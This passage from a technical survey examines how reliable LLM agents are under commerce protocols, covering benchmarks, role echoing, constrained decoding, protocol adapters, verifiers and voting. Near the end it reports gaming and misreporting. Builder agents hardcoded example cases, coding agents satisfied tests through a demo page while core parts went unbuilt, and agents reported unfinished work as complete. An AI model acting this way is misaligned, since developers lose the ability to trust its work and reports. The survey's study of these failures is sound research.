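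| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 215 | 222 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, perform almost equally on a single run but differ greatly in consistency across repeated runs. GPT-6 Astra had the same result in all 20 runs on three-quarters of the tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks but every time on only 13%. The 18 models tested do not include the newest ones, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

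Most failed runs looked like successes. Among the failed runs of 12 models, 85% ended with a normal closing message, and 81% also included a call that changed a record. In 67%, the last tool response contained no explicit error either. But 78% of the failed runs left a wrong value in a database field, 43% made a change that nobody wanted, and 25% left out a required change. Many runs had more than one of these faults.

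Li, Ko and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. On average, 80% involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover, and 10% involved a wrong update with none of these problems beforehand. The researchers checked for tool problems first and gave each run only one label, so a run in which a lookup failed and the agent then refunded the wrong order would count only as a tool problem. The share of failures that involved a wrong update is therefore probably much higher than 10%.

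For 477 of the 507 tasks, ThinkingBox does not grade the agent's final message, so an agent that makes the right change and then tells the customer something false will still pass. This is sensible for a test of office work, since a program can compare databases more reliably than sentences. But when one company's agent deals with another's, the message itself creates an obligation, and ThinkingBox mostly does not measure whether agents get it right.

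### Staying in role

A buyer's agent should also keep acting for the buyer throughout a conversation. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) studied a failure they call echoing, in which an agent drops its assigned identity and takes on its partner's. In one conversation in their paper, *Echoing*, an agent booking a room for a customer began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

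Pairs of agents negotiated over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies in more than 2,500 conversations. Each agent had its own goals and tools, and saw only the other's messages. GPT-4o then read the completed deals and judged whether either agent had stopped acting in its role. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers about 91% of the time on a sample of 150 conversations.

The echoing rate depended heavily on the model. It was 2% to 10% for GPT-5, depending on what the agents were trading, and 64% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Meta's small, old Llama 3.1 models echoed around 10% of the time, less than many larger models, so general ability does not explain the differences. The researchers suspect that training plays a part, because developers train these models to assist people, and the models may have seen far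 more examples of serving customers than of acting as customers. Consistent with this, customer agents echoed more often than seller agents.

Reasoning reduced echoing only slightly, from 37.7% of conversations to 32.8%, and the amount of reasoning made no difference. Telling the agent that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue reduced echoing in some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in more than 60% of conversations.

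Echoing typically began around the seventh or eighth turn. A formal protocol might therefore reduce it by avoiding long bargaining in ordinary language, though the study did not test this. A purchase under a protocol like Flexible Purchase takes three messages, so it would end before most of the agents in the study began echoing.

Shekkizhar and colleagues had more success when they required every reply to have two fields, one for the agent's role and one for the message. With this format, the rate was 9%. This figure is not comparable with the 32.8% for reasoning models in general, because they tried the format only on OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They had to leave out the Gemini models, one of which had the highest rate of all. They report a large improvement for the models they tested, and the format adds almost no overhead.

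Agents can complete a sale without having behaved properly. About 93% of all the conversations ended in a deal, and the researchers found the echoing among those deals. A protocol could prevent some of it. For example, if only the seller may send a quote, software can block a quote from the buyer's agent. But if the buyer's agent starts to see things from the hotel's side and accepts a poor offer, software can't block the acceptance, because the protocol allows it.

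These figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025. The wide gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shows that training can make echoing rare, so newer models may do much better.

### Teams of agents

In many systems, the agents work for the same owner and share a goal. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines how such teams fail. Experts read over 150 records of runs, many of them from teams that write software, and listed 14 kinds of failure. To test the list, three people labeled the same records independently. Their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then applied the labels to over 1,600 runs.

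| Group | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, not knowing when to stop, disobeying the task description |
| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking wrongly, checking too little, stopping too early |

The labels describe what went wrong, not what caused it, so they don't support the conclusion many readers draw from the first row, that poor design causes more failures than weak models. A weak model can disobey even a clear task description. Disobeying the task description and repeating steps together make up over a quarter of all failures, and the first row's share would be far smaller if Cemri and colleagues had attributed those two to the model. The systems also ran on models such as GPT-4o, which newer models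 have long since surpassed.

Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). To separate the effect of the design from that of the model, they changed one and kept the other fixed. They also kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same, so no team could do better merely by using more of them.

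How well a single agent did on a task was the best predictor of whether a team would help. Above a certain level of success, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result and could make it worse. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of the checks on two programming tests. The full statistical model was less precise, explaining only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it picked the best structure for 87% of the new combinations. Kim and colleagues therefore present the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a general law.

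The result fits Ao and colleagues' theorem that a network of agents can't beat an ideal decision maker with the same evidence. A weak agent is far from ideal, so teammates can improve on it. A strong agent has less to gain, and every message between agents can lose information or pass on a mistake. A developer should therefore measure how well a single agent performs before building a team. Neither the theorem nor this advice extends to a buyer and a seller.

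### How close these tests come to a protocol

None of the experiments above gave agents a formal interaction protocol and checked every message against it. SOPBench comes closest to testing whether agents act at the right time, because its program checks each action against the records and the earlier steps, much as a protocol checker would test whether a message is legal. But it tests one agent serving a cooperative or pushy user, so messages never cross in transit and no two agents hold different records.

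*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests coordination more directly. It places agents in a network where each can exchange messages only with its neighbors, and they must elect a leader, agree on a value or solve other standard problems of distributed computing. The best models did well in small networks, but success fell as the networks grew, up to 100 agents. However, the agents had to work out their own method, so a failure could come from a bad method or from mistakes in carrying out a good one.

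A direct test would give two separately built agents the same purchase protocol and let messages arrive late or out of order. It would separately count illegal messages, broken commitments and legal messages that harmed the agent's owner, because software can block only the illegal messages. Existing scores usually combine these counts. For example, a ThinkingBox run is recorded as the same failure whether the agent broke the refund policy or refunded the wrong amount by mistake.

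### Model errors, unclear instructions and poor design

A failure on one of these tests might come from the model, from instructions that a careful person would also misread, or from a system that makes mistakes likely. Some researchers have tried to identify unclear instructions from the conversation itself. *An Empirical Study of the Role of Incompleteness and Ambiguity in Interactions* (Naik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) found that every question GPT-3.5 could not answer correctly in one turn was incomplete or ambiguous. But the study counted a question as ambiguous whenever the user had to add something after the first answer, so a plain mistake by the model also made the question ambiguous.

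With the same instructions, policies and tools, single-run success on ThinkingBox ranges from 66.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 0.2% for MiniMax-M2.5. Few of the tasks can be impossible, because Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 at least once. Li, Ko and colleagues raised Qwen3.8-27B's success from 51.7% to 60.8% by training it with rewards from ThinkingBox's own grading. The simulated customer caused some problems, but probably few. Automatic judges flagged about 6% of its replies as unsupported by the facts it had, and human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of those flags.

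The 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 never passed are harder to explain. They account for 62% of its failed runs, yet Kimi-K3, a weaker model on average, passed at least 75 of them. Claude Opus 5 may have made the same error each time. It may also have read the policy in a reasonable way that the task's author didn't intend, and failed because ThinkingBox accepts only one final state for each task. A less consistent model would then sometimes find the intended reading. Reviewers removed tasks with several defensible outcomes, which makes this second explanation less likely, but a person would have to read the failed runs to settle the question.

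SOP-Bench tests agents on procedures with vague wording and irrelevant details, which Nandi and colleagues kept because real procedures contain them. In one hospital's registration procedure, staff must verify a patient's insurance at two separate steps, with no explanation of how to do it or why it appears twice. Experienced staff know what to do, but an agent has to guess or ask. A low score on such a procedure may therefore reflect missing knowledge more than poor reasoning.

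In two experiments, better design reduced errors without changing the model. Removing the 20 unneeded tools on SOP-Bench eliminated about a fifth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, though it still failed 63% of the tasks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a short, uniform summary of each tool's current fields to the prompt, which raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the altered interfaces from 64% to 81%, eliminating nearly half of its errors. They used a best-case version of their system, so the gain in ordinary use may be smaller.

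The model therefore seems to be the larger source of failure in these tests, though design makes a substantial difference. Poor reasoning explains only some of the model's failures. Reasoning models followed rules much better on SOPBench, which suggests that working through the conditions was difficult there. But reasoning barely reduced echoing, and an agent that repeats a failed call or reports an unfinished job as complete has usually failed to check what happened rather than struggled with a hard problem. A program can often do that checking instead.

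## Enforcing the protocol outside the model

A developer can use ordinary software around a model to restrict the text the model can write, work out which messages the agent may send, check or compare the model's proposals, or handle routine exchanges without any model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of this kind of engineering, argues that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changing the software around a model rather than the model itself. The guarantees these methods provide differ greatly, and none covers everything a correct message needs.

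| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | A finished output fits the schema, if the software supports every rule in it | Whether the values are right and the moment is right |
| Protocol adapter | The agent sends only messages that the protocol allows at that point | Which allowed message to send, and most of its contents |
| External verifier | Accepted proposals satisfy the rules that the verifier checks | Anything outside those rules, and whether the model ever finds an acceptable proposal |
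| Voting | Nothing for certain, but random errors become rare | Errors that most of the votes share |
| Code written in advance | The same input and records produce the same message | Whether the code is right, and cases it doesn't cover |

### Masking tokens that break a schema

Constrained decoding enforces a schema while the model is writing. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema and sets the probability of every other token to zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%, and the software picks a token as usual. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop that runs until the software picks the token that ends the output.

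Suppose a seller's agent has reached the price field of a quote, and the schema requires a number. The model gives a probability of 60% to 10, 15% to 12, and 25% to a quotation mark, which would begin a phrase such as "about ten dollars". The mask removes the quotation mark, which raises the chance of 10 to 60/75, or 80%, and the chance of 12 to 15/75, or 20%. If the right price is 10, the mask has made both the right price and the wrong one more likely, because it allows any number.

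The guarantee depends on how much of the schema language the software supports. In early 2025, Geng and colleagues tested six constrained-decoding systems on nearly 10,000 real schemas for JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. The table shows the results for five of the systems and for a model with no mask. A schema counts as a success if the test output was valid.

| System | Function calls | Hard schemas from GitHub | Hard schemas, counting only those the system accepted |
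|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 90% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 41% | 69% |
| Llamacpp | 95% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's system ran on the company's own model and the others ran on a very small Llama model, so its first two figures are not strictly comparable with the rest. The last column is more informative. OpenAI's system rejected most of the hard schemas but produced valid output for every one it accepted. Outlines accepted far more but usually ran out of time on them.

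Software that silently ignores one of a schema's rules is worse than software that rejects the schema, because a developer notices a rejection at once. On the official test suite for JSON schemas, XGrammar let through forbidden output in 38 of the 45 feature categories, and Guidance did so in one. The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, so its good result is no surprise, and all of these systems have probably improved since. Even so, an ordinary schema check on the finished message is worth adding because it takes almost no effort. Protocol messages such as quotes and acceptances have few fields, so they are closer to the function calls than to the hard schemas.

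### Does a strict format harm reasoning?

Many developers worry that a mask makes a model reason worse. This worry comes largely from *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which found that models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a fixed format. When asked to join the last letters of several names in OpenAI's JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response, so it gave its answer before working anything out. When the model only had to choose from a list of categories, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better.

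Kurt blamed the prompts and badly designed schemas in *Say What You Mean*, a reply written for .txt, a company that works on structured generation. The company has an interest in the matter, but results from Geng and colleagues support Kurt. Geng and colleagues put the reasoning field first, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80.1% without a mask to between 81.6% and 83.8% with one, depending on the system.

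*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Averaged over six open-weight models, asking lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and enforcing lowered it by another 1.6. Qwen3-8B lost more on competition mathematics: 9.1 points when the prompt only asked for JSON, and 15.6 points when the software also enforced it.

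The request lowered scores little or not at all for three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. But GPT-5.4-nano's score on the same mathematics problems fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML, another text format, although enforcing JSON did not lower it.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mask can't make a model less likely to write the correct answer if the mask allows every token of that answer. Let P be the probability that the unmasked model writes the correct answer. At each token of that answer, the mask keeps some share of the total probability, and Z is the product of those shares. The masked model writes the correct answer with probability P/Z, which is at least P because Z can't exceed 1. In the price example, P is 60% and Z is 75%, so the probability rises to 80%.

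The proof holds only if the schema allows the correct answer. A schema that lists "buy" as the only decision will make an agent buy at any price. The proof also assumes that the reasoning before the answer is fixed, so it doesn't cover a mask that applies to the reasoning too. In Lee and colleagues' single-step tests, the models reasoned inside the required format, which may have caused the extra loss. Nguyen and colleagues found no such loss in their experiments on small and medium-sized open-weight models, so the loss probably depends on the model and the task.

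The practical answer is to let the model reason freely and apply the mask only to the message. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes how to do this in a single response by having the software switch on the mask when the model writes a chosen trigger token. Every output fitted the format, and the method used 5 to 20 extra tokens. The trigger must be one the model won't write by accident. When the mask came on too early, it cut the reasoning short, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped by more than 30%.

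A well-designed mask needn't make a model's answers worse, but it won't do much about errors of meaning. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the worrying case in small models "wrong answer, valid schema". *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that errors of meaning remain after masking has fixed the structure.

### How an adapter works out the legal messages

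Constrained decoding can't tell whether a payment is due. The adapter in Kiko can, because it also uses the agent's record of earlier messages. Chopra and colleagues give an example in which a buyer's agent has requested a fig as purchase 1 and jam as purchase 2, and has paid $10 for the fig. The adapter compares this record with the protocol and offers the agent two partly completed forms:

- A request with a blank ID and a blank item, for starting a new purchase.
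- A payment for purchase 2, with "jam" already filled in and the amount left blank.

The adapter doesn't offer another payment for the fig, because the record already contains a payment for purchase 1. The decision maker can complete either form, both or neither. The adapter then checks whether the completed forms conflict with each other, sends them and adds them to the record.

A language model in this position receives a short list of options and fills in the blanks, so it doesn't need to keep track of its purchases. With hundreds of open purchases the list would be long, but ordinary code can shorten it before the model sees it. In one of Chopra and colleagues' sample programs, the agent looks at its payment forms at 5 p.m. every day and completes only those for goods that have arrived. The protocol allows earlier payment, so waiting for delivery is the buyer's own policy, and a developer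 can write it as code instead of relying on a prompt.

Peach is a similar system for Langshaw, a newer protocol language from the same group. A Langshaw protocol states which role has "sayso" over each piece of information, meaning the authority to set it. If the seller has sayso over the total, the adapter refuses any total the buyer's agent tries to set. An attempt can also fail because the other side has just taken a conflicting action. The adapter reports the failure, and the developer decides what the agent should do next.

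### Strabo and Google's checkout protocol

These adapters come from academic research and may not work with protocols that companies actually use. In June 2026, Christie and colleagues tested this by applying Strabo to the checkout part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). UCP's designers describe it with schemas, prose and sample messages. A shopper's agent creates a checkout, may update it, and then completes or cancels it.

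When Christie and colleagues tried to formalize this, they found that UCP assumes, without saying so, that the shopper's agent waits for a reply to each operation before starting the next. Suppose the agent corrects the delivery address and immediately completes the order. If the network delays the correction, the merchant processes the completion first and ships to the old address, even though both messages fit their schemas. A programmer who writes one request after another might satisfy the assumption without noticing it, but an agent that issues several tool calls at once to save time could easily break it.

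In the formal version, the order of events depends on information. The shopper's agent can complete a checkout only after the merchant has confirmed creating it, and the merchant can confirm only what the agent has asked for. The protocol has no update operation, so to change the address, the agent cancels the checkout and creates a new one with its own identifier. The completion includes the new identifier, so a cancellation that arrives late can't change which address the merchant uses.

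The drawback is that the merchant can't tell whether a shopper who cancels has changed their mind or is correcting an address. Christie and colleagues wrote a second version of the protocol in which every change carries a version identifier. The identifiers distinguish the versions but don't put them in order, so the agents need another rule, such as treating the highest version as final.

A formal protocol can still leave decisions open. The simpler version allows the shopper's agent to send a completion and a cancellation at the same time. Depending on how the developer configures the shared server, either the first message to arrive takes effect or the merchant receives both and has to choose. Because this conflict is visible in the protocol, a developer can decide in advance how to handle it.

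They also noticed a problem with repeated requests. UCP requires each request to carry a key so that the merchant's server can recognize duplicates. Google's sample client generates a new random key for every request. If the network delivers the same request twice, the keys match and the server can recognize the duplicate. But if the agent retries after a timeout, the second request has a new key, and the server could treat it as a second order.

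To test Strabo, Christie and colleagues connected a Peach agent to Google's sample merchant server through a proxy, which translated each of the agent's actions into the web requests that the server expects. The agent completed checkouts. Its code came to 97 lines, compared with 915 for Google's sample client. The proxy adds another 163 lines, but the total of 260 is still less than a third of Google's. Line counts are a crude measure, though, and a company may write sample code more to demonstrate features than to be brief.

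Christie and colleagues present this as a demonstration that the approach is feasible, not as a thorough test of conformance. The trial shows that an adapter can take over the rule-following in an existing commercial protocol. People wrote the agents' decision code and no language model took part, so the trial did not measure how often a model would pick the wrong action from the adapter's list or fill in the wrong value.

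### Proposals that a program can check

An external verifier checks the model's proposals, and it can check rules that aren't part of any protocol. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a general form of this. In LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a complete plan, and a set of critics examines it. Some critics are programs that test hard requirements, such as whether every step is possible, and others may judge style. A controller combines their feedback into a new prompt, and the model tries again until the plan passes every hard check or the budget runs out.

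Any output of the loop is correct in every respect the hard critics check, however poor the model is. A poor model is just less likely to produce an output that passes. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 82% of ordinary block-stacking problems within 15 rounds of feedback, but only about 10% when the actions had unrelated names. The paper's claim that LLMs can't plan is now dated, since the best models rival classical planners. The loop doesn't depend on that claim, though, and a stronger model needs fewer rounds.

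In a sale, a critic could recompute a quote with a bulk discount and send back any difference from the model's total. In the retry formula, this critic would catch every arithmetic error but none of the errors it doesn't check for. But if the critic can calculate the total exactly, there is little reason to have the model do it. The loop is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as with a delivery route that has to meet a dozen conditions.

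### Voting through a million steps

When a program can't check whether a step is right, it can still check whether several answers agree. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used such agreement checks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering.

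MAKER made a fresh call to the model for every move. Each prompt contained the rule for choosing moves, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The software repeated each call until one answer led every other by a fixed number of votes, *k*. It also threw out answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, on the theory that they probably came from faulty reasoning.

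If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer, and the votes are independent, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where k is the required lead in votes. Suppose p is 99.8%. Without voting, a flawless run of a million moves is practically impossible. With a required lead of two votes, a flawless run has about a 1.5% chance. With a lead of three, the chance of a wrong move falls to about 8 in a billion and the whole run succeeds about 99% of the time, but it takes more than three million calls.

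A short program can solve the same puzzle instantly, so the method is more interesting than the solution. The method worked because the prompt supplied the rule and each move has one right answer that software can compare exactly. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If the model gave the same wrong answer nearly every time, voting would only confirm it.

Protocol messages are fairly well suited to voting. Three copies of a model can each complete the same form, and a program can easily check whether they chose the same message and amount. Three paragraphs of negotiation are much harder to compare, because offers may mean the same thing despite different wording, or different things despite similar wording.

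### Letting models write the routine

If an exchange happens often, a developer can have a model write code for it once and then run that code each time. The code may contain mistakes, but it doesn't change from one run to the next, and the developer can test it before deploying it.

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes Agora, a system in which agents can set up protocol enforcement themselves. Two agents start by using ordinary language. If they exchange the same kind of message often enough, they negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of the format, and each can have its model write a routine to handle its side of the exchange. Later messages carry a hash, a short code computed from the document's text, so that the recipient knows which protocol applies. If a routine fails, the agents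 return to ordinary language.

In one demonstration, a tour company's agent regularly asked a weather agent for forecasts. The two agents agreed that a query would contain a location and a date, and a reply would contain the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimeters and one of four weather conditions. Negotiating this protocol and writing the routines cost 4.3 cents, while each exchange in ordinary language cost about 2 cents, so the savings covered the setup cost by the third use. In a larger demonstration with 100 agents, 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 in ordinary language.

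Marro and colleagues mainly report results on cost, and don't report how often the agents' answers were right. The hash proves that both agents have the same document, but they may still interpret it differently, for instance if it gives dates without a time zone. Neither agent's routine would crash, so the agents would have no reason to go back to ordinary language and would repeat the mistake in every exchange.

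Much also depends on whether models write good code for agents. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 25 tasks in which a coding agent has to build or improve another agent. In the ten tasks that start from nothing, the builder gets a written requirement and two example cases, and the researchers then test the finished agent on six cases the builder hasn't seen. Eleven builds scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of them had its two examples written directly into the code. The best builder averaged 19.1 on unseen cases, and over half of the test runs the researchers traced crashed, timed out or were otherwise invalid.

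Part of the drop comes from the test's design. Wang and colleagues wrote the unseen cases to cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, so an agent could handle the examples and still fail. But the builders had the full requirement, and a customer would expect them to follow it. The tasks, which include proving theorems and translating scientific PDFs, are also much harder than a weather query, and the builders used models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer ones have overtaken. AgentSWE is therefore of little use for judging whether Agora's small routines are reliable, but it is strong evidence against trusting a routine just because it works on a couple of examples.

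Builds also varied between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol built the same tutoring feature three times under the same conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. Writing code in advance helps because this variation then occurs during development rather than while the agent is running, so a developer can discard the two bad versions before anyone relies on them.

The developer then needs good tests, but a high score on them isn't always enough. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents at Microsoft to build a reusable library for displaying tables. In 12 runs, the agents could run 222 tests but not read them. In seven of those runs, they passed at least 221 tests while one or more of the library's four main parts was missing or unused. They had put the behavior directly into the demonstration page that the tests ran on. The equivalent precaution for a trading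 routine is to test the code that will actually send the messages, using late, duplicate and conflicting messages that the builder hasn't seen. The developer can also keep the finished routine wrapped in a protocol adapter, so that a bug can't produce an illegal message.

### A legal payment for the wrong item

Suppose an owner tells a buyer's agent to order the same jam as last month. That was strawberry, but the model reads the wrong line of the order history and requests raspberry as purchase 2, under the Flexible Purchase protocol. The seller ships it. The adapter offers a payment form for purchase 2, and the model fills in $10. The payment then goes through every check:

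| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The ID and item are text and the amount is a number | Pass |
| Protocol | The buyer has requested purchase 2 and has not yet paid for it | Pass |
| Authority | The buyer's agent may choose the item and make the payment | Pass |
| Consistency | The item in the payment is the item in the request | Pass |
| Delivery | The seller has shipped what the buyer requested | Pass |

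The payment couldn't have named any other item, because the adapter copied "raspberry jam" from the request. Copying prevents the agent from requesting one thing and paying for another, but it also carries the original mistake forward. The model made that mistake when it filled in the item in the request. Tango would find nothing wrong with the protocol either. Voting would help if the mistake was a random slip, but not if the order history is laid out so confusingly that most copies of the model misread it.

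Catching the error requires knowing what the owner wanted, which isn't in the protocol. If the shop's records list last month's order in separate fields, a program can look up the item and compare it with the request. It has to do this before the agent sends the request, because by the time payment is due, the seller has already posted the jam, and refusing to pay would make the seller bear the cost of the buyer's mistake.

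A program can't check an agent's choice against other instructions, such as a request for "something nice for breakfast". The agent can show its choice to the owner before ordering, but approving every item could take the owner as much effort as doing the shopping. A developer could require approval only for items that exceed a certain price or that the owner has never bought. Wrong choices of this kind are common enough to plan for, as the wrong database values in ThinkingBox showed.

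### The case for leaving more to the model

Every remedy here works by ruling out some actions, and sometimes it will rule out the right one. Suppose the seller has run out of strawberry jam and would like to offer raspberry at a discount. Flexible Purchase has no message for that. An information protocol lets the order of messages vary but fixes which messages exist, so the seller's agent can only ship the strawberry jam or do nothing. Two agents talking in ordinary language would settle this in a couple of sentences. To add a message for substitutions, someone has to change the protocol, and both companies have to adopt the new version.

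The argument for tight control is also weaker for stronger models. They recover from more surprises, as o4-mini did with the river crossing. Their performance drops less when they must use a specific format, and they make fewer of the errors the checks are meant to catch. A fixed workflow with a branch for every foreseeable problem may then fail more often than the model would, because the workflow stops at the first problem its author didn't foresee. This is a good argument against scripting an agent's decisions, but a weaker one against using an adapter, which leaves the decisions to the model and adds very little overhead even if the model rarely needs it.

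Some standards are built around ordinary language. The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), from the standards body Ecma International, puts messages in a simple JSON envelope with a field that specifies the format of the contents, which can be plain text, structured data or audio. Agents describe what they can do in readable "contracts", and a company can replace a contract without negotiating a new schema version with everyone who uses it. If a shop starts offering gift wrapping, its agent can say so in a sentence, and a buyer's agent can ask for it the same day.

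The trial evidence for NLIP so far concerns speed. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *The Cost of a Hop* that NLIP passed simple messages between agents about eight to ten times faster than a standard A2A library on two computers and about four times faster on a third. The difference came almost entirely from setting up connections, and it nearly disappeared when a language model had to do some work along the way. The researchers didn't measure whether the agents understood each other, so the results aren't evidence for or against using ordinary language.

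*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) opposes the use of human language between agents on principle. It argues that turning a model's internal state, a very large set of numbers, into words loses information, so agents gradually diverge as they talk. Information is lost, but the same argument would count even more against a form with three fields, which carries far less of the internal state than a paragraph does and works well because the recipient needs only those three facts. The paper also objects that ordinary language is ambiguous, which was the problem with the two meanings of "quote".

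An agent can use both NLIP and an information protocol. NLIP's envelope can carry a structured message as easily as a sentence, and the designer of an information protocol can include a free-text message that creates no obligation. The seller's agent could use that message to offer raspberry jam at a discount. If the buyer's agent decides to buy, it sends a new request for raspberry, and the adapter handles the purchase from there.
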